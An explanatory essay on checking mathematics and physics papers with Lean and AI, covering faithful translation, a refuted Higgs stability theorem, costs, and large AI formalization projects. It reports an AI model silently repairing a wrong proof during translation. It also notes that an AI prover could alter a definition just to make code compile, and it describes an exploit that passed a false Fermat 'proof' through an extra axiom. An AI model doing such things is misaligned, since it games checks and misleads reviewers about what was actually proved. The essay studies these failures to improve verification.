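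One of their examples is the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a written proof with the wrong factorization, (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, that product equals −1, but the polynomial equals 1. When asked to turn the argument into Lean, the model used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true and the formal proof is valid, but the written proof is still wrong.

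They found similar differences in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI released a written proof that solutions can break down in finite time, along with a formalization in Lean. One lemma in the written proof controls the first m derivatives of a function by using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean result needs m + 5, so it is weaker. The Lean proof also uses different inequalities to bound the effect of pressure, and the resulting bound is hard to compare with the written one.

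Such differences don't make the main theorem false. The Lean proof needed only its own lemmas, and Bastounis and colleagues accept that it establishes the theorem. They also don't claim that the written proof is wrong. But anyone who wants to use the stronger lemma has to check the written argument, since the Lean proof doesn't establish that lemma.

Because the Higgs theorem was false, an AI system could have searched forever without finding a proof if a physicist had fixed the faithful definition of stability in advance. The easiest way to get the code to compile would then have been to change the definition. A guarantee that "the theorem is correct" helps only if the formal theorem is the one the physicist intended.

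#### The hardness argument

Bastounis and colleagues support their general claim with an imaginary textbook. It lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients, picks one of them, p, and defines n as the smallest natural number for which

p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, x_k. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and observes that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial if n exists. But if the equation has a solution for every n, then r is undefined, and a faithful translator should refuse to translate the sentence.

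To know when to refuse, the translator must work out whether n exists. This can be extremely hard, because polynomial equations can encode computer programs. For any program, there is a polynomial with nine unknowns for which the equation has a solution exactly when the program stops on input n. For that polynomial, n exists exactly when the program runs for ever on at least one input.

No algorithm can answer this question for all programs, even given a perfect method for the halting problem, which is deciding whether a program stops on one given input. Adding layers of "for every" and "there is" to the definition of n makes the question harder, without any upper limit. This is why Bastounis and colleagues call faithful translation harder than any computational problem, by which they mean any problem a computer could solve by taking a finite number of limits.

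Lean would not warn the translator. For the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, every n has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so the number in the textbook doesn't exist. But Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 if the set is empty. Code that uses it would therefore set n to 0 and r to 1, and still prove the identity.

#### What it means for ordinary papers

The hardness theorem rules out a program that translates every possible text correctly, but it doesn't show how often a program will fail on ordinary papers. Similarly, no algorithm solves the halting problem for every program, yet programmers regularly prove that particular programs stop. The theorem also applies to any fixed procedure a person could follow, so it gives no reason to prefer human translators.

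The Higgs theorem is far from the worst case. Stability has the same pattern as the existence of n, "there is a number such that for every choice of the others", but its variables are real numbers instead of natural numbers. For polynomial inequalities in real numbers, Tarski's theorem provides a method that always gives an answer. The translator's difficulty would have been choosing between two well-defined meanings of "bounded in all directions", and the hardness theorem does not apply to that choice.

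The theorem also assumes that the translator must either translate the text or declare it untranslatable. A more cautious translator could list the existence of n as an assumption and prove the identity from it. Mathlib has another function for the smallest number, `Nat.find`, which requires a proof that such a number exists. Readers could then see the assumption, though they would still have to judge whether the textbook justified it.

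Meta's textbook project is better evidence of how AI translators perform. In spring 2026 the company announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who examined the result. Meta claimed in its paper to have formalized 56% of the target statements in one book, but one of these users, Jack McCarthy, could not find any without a fatal error. Meta had relied mainly on other AI systems to check whether the translations were faithful. These complaints concern particular books and the models of that time, so they don't give a general failure rate either. They do show that very little of a project's code may be faithful even when plenty of it compiles.

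### Conventions and meaning in physics

A physics formula often depends on conventions that appear elsewhere in the paper, or nowhere at all. In Tooby-Smith's version of the two-doublet potential, the term with m₁₂² has a minus sign in front. Suppose another paper uses a plus sign, and someone copies its parameter values without noticing. The stable marginal potential

V = −‖Φ₁ − Φ₂‖² + ‖Φ₁ − Φ₂‖⁴

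has m₁₁² = m₂₂² = m₁₂² = −1 in Tooby-Smith's convention. With the opposite sign, the same three numbers give −‖Φ₁ + Φ₂‖² for the quadratic part. When the doublets are equal, the quartic part vanishes and V falls without limit. Lean could prove that the first potential is stable and that the second is unstable, but it could not tell which of them the other paper meant.

Inner products have a similar ambiguity. Mathlib takes the complex conjugate of the first vector, as physicists do, while many mathematics books conjugate the second. The difference reverses the sign of the imaginary part of Φ₁†Φ₂. This doesn't affect Tooby-Smith's refutation, because swapping the names of the two doublets restores the original potential. But in other calculations, such as those for quark mixing, the sign of an imaginary part distinguishes matter from antimatter.

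Lean can catch conventions that clash within a project. Tooby-Smith defines ξ₁ as minus the real part of m₁₂² and ξ₂ as plus its imaginary part. If he had got either sign wrong, the proof of his lemma that rewrites the potential in terms of K₀ and **K** would have failed. But Lean can't catch an unintended convention that a project follows consistently, such as the ½ in front of λ₁.

Checking units reveals only some of these mistakes. Physicists often give the strength of the Higgs field in empty space as 246 GeV, but in the notation used here the length of the doublet is 174 GeV. The two numbers differ by a factor of √2 because of a convention for writing the field. Someone who set ‖Φ‖ to 246 GeV and used the measured Higgs mass of 125 GeV would get about 0.065 for λ instead of 0.13. A unit check would miss this error because both field strengths are in GeV.

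Other choices require a physicist's judgement about what a definition is for. A mathematician could confirm that Tooby-Smith's definition of stability means "bounded from below", but a physicist might want a stricter definition that requires a state of lowest energy, or one that includes quantum corrections. Lean can check proofs about each version, but it can't determine which one a particular calculation needs.

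### Does it help if a person wrote the code?

Tooby-Smith argues that making no extensive use of AI gives an extra guarantee that his results are physically correct and that the formal statements match what he intended. Writing a definition by hand forces an author to make choices, such as the order of the quantifiers, that are easy to overlook in finished code. There was also no AI prover that could have changed the definition to make the proof easier.

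A definition written by a person can still be wrong. Someone who shared the 2006 paper's mistake could have written the wrong definition of stability in Lean. Douglas and colleagues wrote their first axioms for a quantum field by hand, and some of the axioms were wrong. Human authorship is evidence that someone thought about the meaning, but other people still need to read the definitions.

They also need to look for different mistakes in a refutation than in a proof. A definition of stability that is too weak could make the false theorem appear true, while one that is too strong could produce a false counterexample. For instance, if "stable" required V never to fall below zero, the ordinary Standard Model potential would count as unstable, because its lowest value is negative.

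Tooby-Smith makes these checks fairly easy by printing the argument in 30 numbered steps, with English in the left column and the corresponding Lean in the right. A reader who doesn't trust the Lean code can also confirm the counterexample with a page of algebra.

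## Checking many physics papers: cost, coverage and other ways to find errors

One reader can compare thirty steps with their Lean translation, but theoretical physicists publish thousands of papers a year. Checking even a fraction of them would take a great deal of Lean code and many people to read its definitions.

Until recently, writing the proofs took too much work for this to be possible. In 2005 Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated that formalizing one page of an undergraduate mathematics textbook takes a working week. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* applies this estimate to OpenAI's 166-page paper on fluid flow. If a page of research takes 20 times as long as a textbook page, which is only a guess, people would have needed 132,800 hours to formalize the paper. OpenAI verified the proof in Lean in 17 hours.

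### What AI has formalized in mathematics

The largest single proof so far is of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that maps which theorems depend on which. They used the map to choose what to prove next and could search plain-language descriptions of earlier theorems for results to reuse.

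The models produced about six billion tokens (word fragments), which would cost about $300,000 at an assumed price of $50 per million. Reviewing the formal statement took very little work, because Mathlib already contained a statement of Fermat's Last Theorem and a program confirmed that the two matched. A physics paper usually has no such reference version, so someone has to read its formal statement.

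AI agents can also work from a paper alone. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved which arrangement of spheres is densest in eight dimensions, and she and four colleagues then solved the problem in 24. Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work* reports that the start-up Math, Inc. formalized both proofs with an AI system called Gauss. For the 24-dimensional proof, Gauss received only the paper and wrote about 120,000 lines of code. Sidharth Hariharan and his colleagues had spent two years formalizing the eight-dimensional proof and had planned to leave part of the work for a student's thesis. Math, Inc. finished that formalization without warning them.

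Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. said that many areas of mathematics were still out of reach because Lean lacked the building blocks. The Fermat project suggests that agents can now build many of them, though this can be expensive.

New results can appear faster than people can formally check them, as OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026 shows. According to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the company's models worked on each result for three hours on average. More than half of the papers, including the three that were later retracted, came without Lean code. When a paper does have code, the code may cover only part of it. Xena gives the example of a paper that claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but whose main Lean theorem is only Corollary 5.4.

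Google DeepMind has formalized far more papers. In December 2026 it released *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-written Lean versions of 27,939 papers in mathematics and computer science. None of them contains a `sorry`, but some depend on what the project calls megatheorems, known results that cannot yet be proved with the library and are added as axioms. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (2026) explains that each paper's record lists its megatheorems, so readers can see which proofs are conditional.

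In 1,109 of the papers, the AI reported that it had refuted a key result. *DeepMind turned 28,000 papers into code* (Noles, 2026) puts this at 4.0% overall, 2.1% in mathematics and 5.9% in computer science. The true error rate could be higher or lower. An AI system can refute a statement that it mistranslated, or one that leaves an obvious assumption unstated. It can also miss a real error by silently repairing the argument, as GPT-6 Astra did with the wrong factorization that Bastounis and colleagues gave it.

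### Authors who check their own papers

The mathematician Mitchell Taylor attended a Lean course in autumn 2025, missed several lectures and describes himself as probably the worst student in the class. Still, about ten hours of teaching were enough for him to check later that an AI model had stated his theorems correctly. In February 2026 his collaborator Jaume de Dios Pont suggested trying this on their own work, and within a month they had two joint papers in Lean. Taylor reports that more than a dozen colleagues have since done the same.

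He also uses Lean while a paper is still in progress. A paper of more than 100 pages on differential equations might have five or six largely separate parts that must fit together at the end. Once Lean has checked one part, he can take more risks with the others.

*A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, provides prompts for formalizing any paper under 150 pages that needs nothing beyond Mathlib. The AI model writes the definitions and proofs, and the author checks that the formal theorem is the intended one. To practise this check, the group had a model translate a theorem into Lean twice, once correctly and once with a subtle mistake, then tried to identify the correct version. Physicists could do the same exercise with two definitions of a stable potential.

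The computing need not be expensive. Anthropic's researchers used three personal subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes, in three days. At an assumed $200 a month each, the subscriptions would cost $600 for a full month.

For physicists, the harder condition is that a paper must rely only on Mathlib. A paper about a Higgs potential can come close, but one about the strong force usually can't.

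### An estimate for one subfield

This example uses papers that derive stability tests for Higgs potentials with additional fields. These papers suit Lean better than most of physics does. Every figure in this table is an assumption, and so is the price of $100 for an hour of an expert's time.

| Item | Assumed figures | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Missing definitions | Physlib covers 40% of 500 papers; the other 300 need 50 new definitions, at 40 expert hours each | $200,000 |
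| Computing | $200 for each of the 500 papers | $100,000 |
| Reviewing statements | 6 expert hours for each of the 500 papers | $300,000 |
| Following up discrepancies | 5% of the papers, at 20 expert hours each | $50,000 |
| Total | | $650,000 |

Reviewing statements costs the most. Expert time as a whole comes to 5,500 hours, or about three years of full-time work, and makes up 85% of the total cost. Computing makes up the other 15%. Checking only the 200 papers that the library already covers would cost $180,000, or $900 per paper instead of $1,300.

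The computing figure is the least certain. At more than $600 per paper, computing would cost more than reviewing statements. The Vinogradov project suggests that $600 is ample for a self-contained argument. But the Fermat proof cost about $2,300 per page of Andrew Wiles's 129-page original paper, at the assumed token price, because the agents also had to formalize much of the mathematics behind it. A physics paper that relies on a long chain of earlier results could be similarly expensive.

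Review would be cheaper if authors did it, because an outsider has to work out what a paper means before judging the translation. If authors needed two hours instead of six, review would cost $100,000, and the missing definitions would become the largest expense. This favours checking new papers before publication over working through old ones, whose authors may have moved on to other work.

### Recalculation, computer algebra and reading

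For many errors, there are much cheaper tests. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked experts for 50 unpublished research calculations, most of which a specialist could do in about a day or less. Each had a definite answer, such as the rate at which hypothetical particles called axions turn into light inside a solid. The team converted almost all the answers to numbers so that software could grade them. GPT-6 Astra, with internet access, got 49 right at an average cost of $2.33.

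At first Astra seemed to have made several more mistakes. The team took these disagreements back to the experts, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. The corrected solutions showed that Astra's answers were right.

The experience of Chandra and colleagues suggests a simple way to find errors, although they did not set out to test one. An AI model recalculates a published result without seeing the answer, and an expert investigates if the two differ. Recalculating five results from each of the 500 papers in the estimate would cost about $5,800 at the same price, not counting the experts' time. That is less than 1% of the cost of formalizing the papers.

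Such disagreements are often worth an expert's time. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an expert audit of six physics benchmarks. Flaws in the benchmarks accounted for 63% of the error cases the experts examined, and all six had problems such as wrong reference solutions, ambiguous questions or grading mistakes. Published papers have usually had more scrutiny than answer keys, so a model is probably right less often when it disagrees with a paper than when it disagrees with an answer key.

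Agreement is weaker evidence, because the model may have memorized the published answer. Astra still solved 46 of the 50 problems without internet access, and Chandra and colleagues infer that the leading models have memorized large parts of the physics literature. A model asked for a stability test for two Higgs doublets might therefore repeat the theorem from 2006, including its mistake.

Computer algebra can find a lost factor or a wrong sign in a long derivation. It would have found little in the 2006 paper, where the algebra was correct and the mistake was in the logic. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark in which AI models reproduce and extend theoretical physics research, found a similar limit. In 209 pairs of answers, giving the models tools reduced calculation errors from 123 to 67, but conceptual errors rose from 70 to 75.

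An AI model can also read a paper as a referee would, without calculating or formalizing anything. This is quick, but the model's objections may be mistaken, and it can miss real gaps. Several AI reviews missed the gaps that Lean exposed in the August 2026 paper on subcategories. Asking the model for a counterexample is more useful, because a person can check one without trusting the model. If a model had produced Tooby-Smith's potential, a person could have confirmed the counterexample with a page of algebra.

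Expert readers can find deep errors too, but few papers get as intensive a review as Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Two months into that review, in 1993, a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took Wiles a year to repair.

Formal proof is worth the extra work when a paper makes a claim about every case. A recalculation tests one set of numbers, whereas the 2006 theorem covered every choice of fourteen parameters. Formal proof also produces definitions and lemmas that make the next paper easier to check. If a paper's main result is a decay rate that physicists will compare with an experiment, two independent calculations and a few numerical tests are usually enough.

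### Would a numerical test have caught the 2006 error?

A numerical test would have exposed the error if someone had tried it on the right potential. Suppose a physicist suspects Tooby-Smith's counterexample and draws all eight field components at random from the same bell curve. The resulting directions **k** are spread evenly through the ball. The physicist then calculates the lowest value of V along each direction. For large D, a short integration shows that V falls below −D in a fraction of about

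3/(256 D²)

of the directions. Ten thousand random directions would therefore typically give a lowest value of roughly −10, and a million would give roughly −100. Someone who stopped at ten thousand might take −10 for the bottom. Someone who kept going would see the lowest value continue to fall.

A program that minimizes V by changing the fields step by step should do better. Along the curve on which V falls without limit, V is about −A^(4/3), where A is the length of each doublet. V falls more steeply as the fields grow, so the program would not converge to a minimum.

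The difficulty is choosing that potential, because the theorem fails only for marginal potentials, and parameters drawn at random almost never give one. A more natural test would draw the fourteen parameters at random many times and compare the theorem's result with a numerical minimization. Even in a million trials, the theorem and an accurate minimization would probably agree every time, which would have made physicists more confident in a false theorem.

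Trying small whole numbers would be better, because they often satisfy exact equations. The counterexample uses only values between −2 and 2. The fourteen parameters have about 6.1 billion combinations of whole numbers in that range, so a full search would be laborious. A search limited to marginal potentials would be much smaller, but a physicist who thought of it would already suspect where the theorem fails. Rounding could also spoil the comparison by turning an exact zero in J₄ into a tiny positive or negative number.

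A Lean proof that condition C implies stability is incomplete until it covers the marginal case, so nobody has to guess which potential to try.

### Who would act on the results

Correcting one confirmed error took a journal and four cooperative authors almost four months. A large project could report a thousand possible errors at once. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reports in *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026) that the records in *Formal Papers* mark the work as reviewed by AI agents and the original authors as not yet contacted. If an expert spent an assumed two hours on each of the 1,109 reported refutations, the first look alone would take more than a year of full-time work.

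Before a journal considers a correction, an expert should confirm the counterexample by hand, and the authors should then explain what they meant. Publishing a list of suspect papers first would embarrass some authors over mistakes made in translating their work into Lean. But no one is clearly responsible for the expert check, since journals seldom employ people who read Lean and authors have little reason to pay for a check of their old work.

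Authors have more to gain from computer-checking new papers. *Papers with computer-checked proofs* (2025) argues that they have a direct incentive to reduce referees' work, because referees cause long delays when they check proofs or only seem to. It cites the mathematician N. G. de Bruijn's view that referees of computer-checked work could concentrate on whether a paper is "interesting and new".

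The mathematician Benjamin Friedman argues in *Human skepticism and formal verification* that Lean's verification cannot replace human scepticism. He believes results that Lean has verified, but considers that belief basically an appeal to authority until he has studied them himself. In physics, a referee would also have to judge whether the starting point makes sense, so formal proof would shorten the referee's work but not replace it.

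The Fermat proof alone is more than five times the size of Mathlib, which is more code than any group of volunteer maintainers could review line by line. Liehr and colleagues distinguish a one-off check, where the code only has to compile and state the right theorem, from a library that other people will build on. Most proofs in the estimate above could therefore stay outside Physlib. The 50 new definitions would still need careful work, about 290 hours for each of Physlib's seven maintainers if they shared it equally.

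Checking on this scale also requires automatically checking which axioms each proof uses. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a bug in how Lean handled text. Lean's compiled code and its logical definition gave different results for the same operation, and the company used the contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The editor showed its usual check marks. The kernel was not at fault, and `#print axioms` revealed an extra axiom that allowed Lean to rely on the compiled code.

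For thousands of papers, a program would have to compare every such list with a set of approved axioms. That set would have to include more than Lean's three standard axioms, because otherwise the program would reject every proof that relies on a megatheorem. Experts would also have to review each megatheorem, but only once, however many papers use it.
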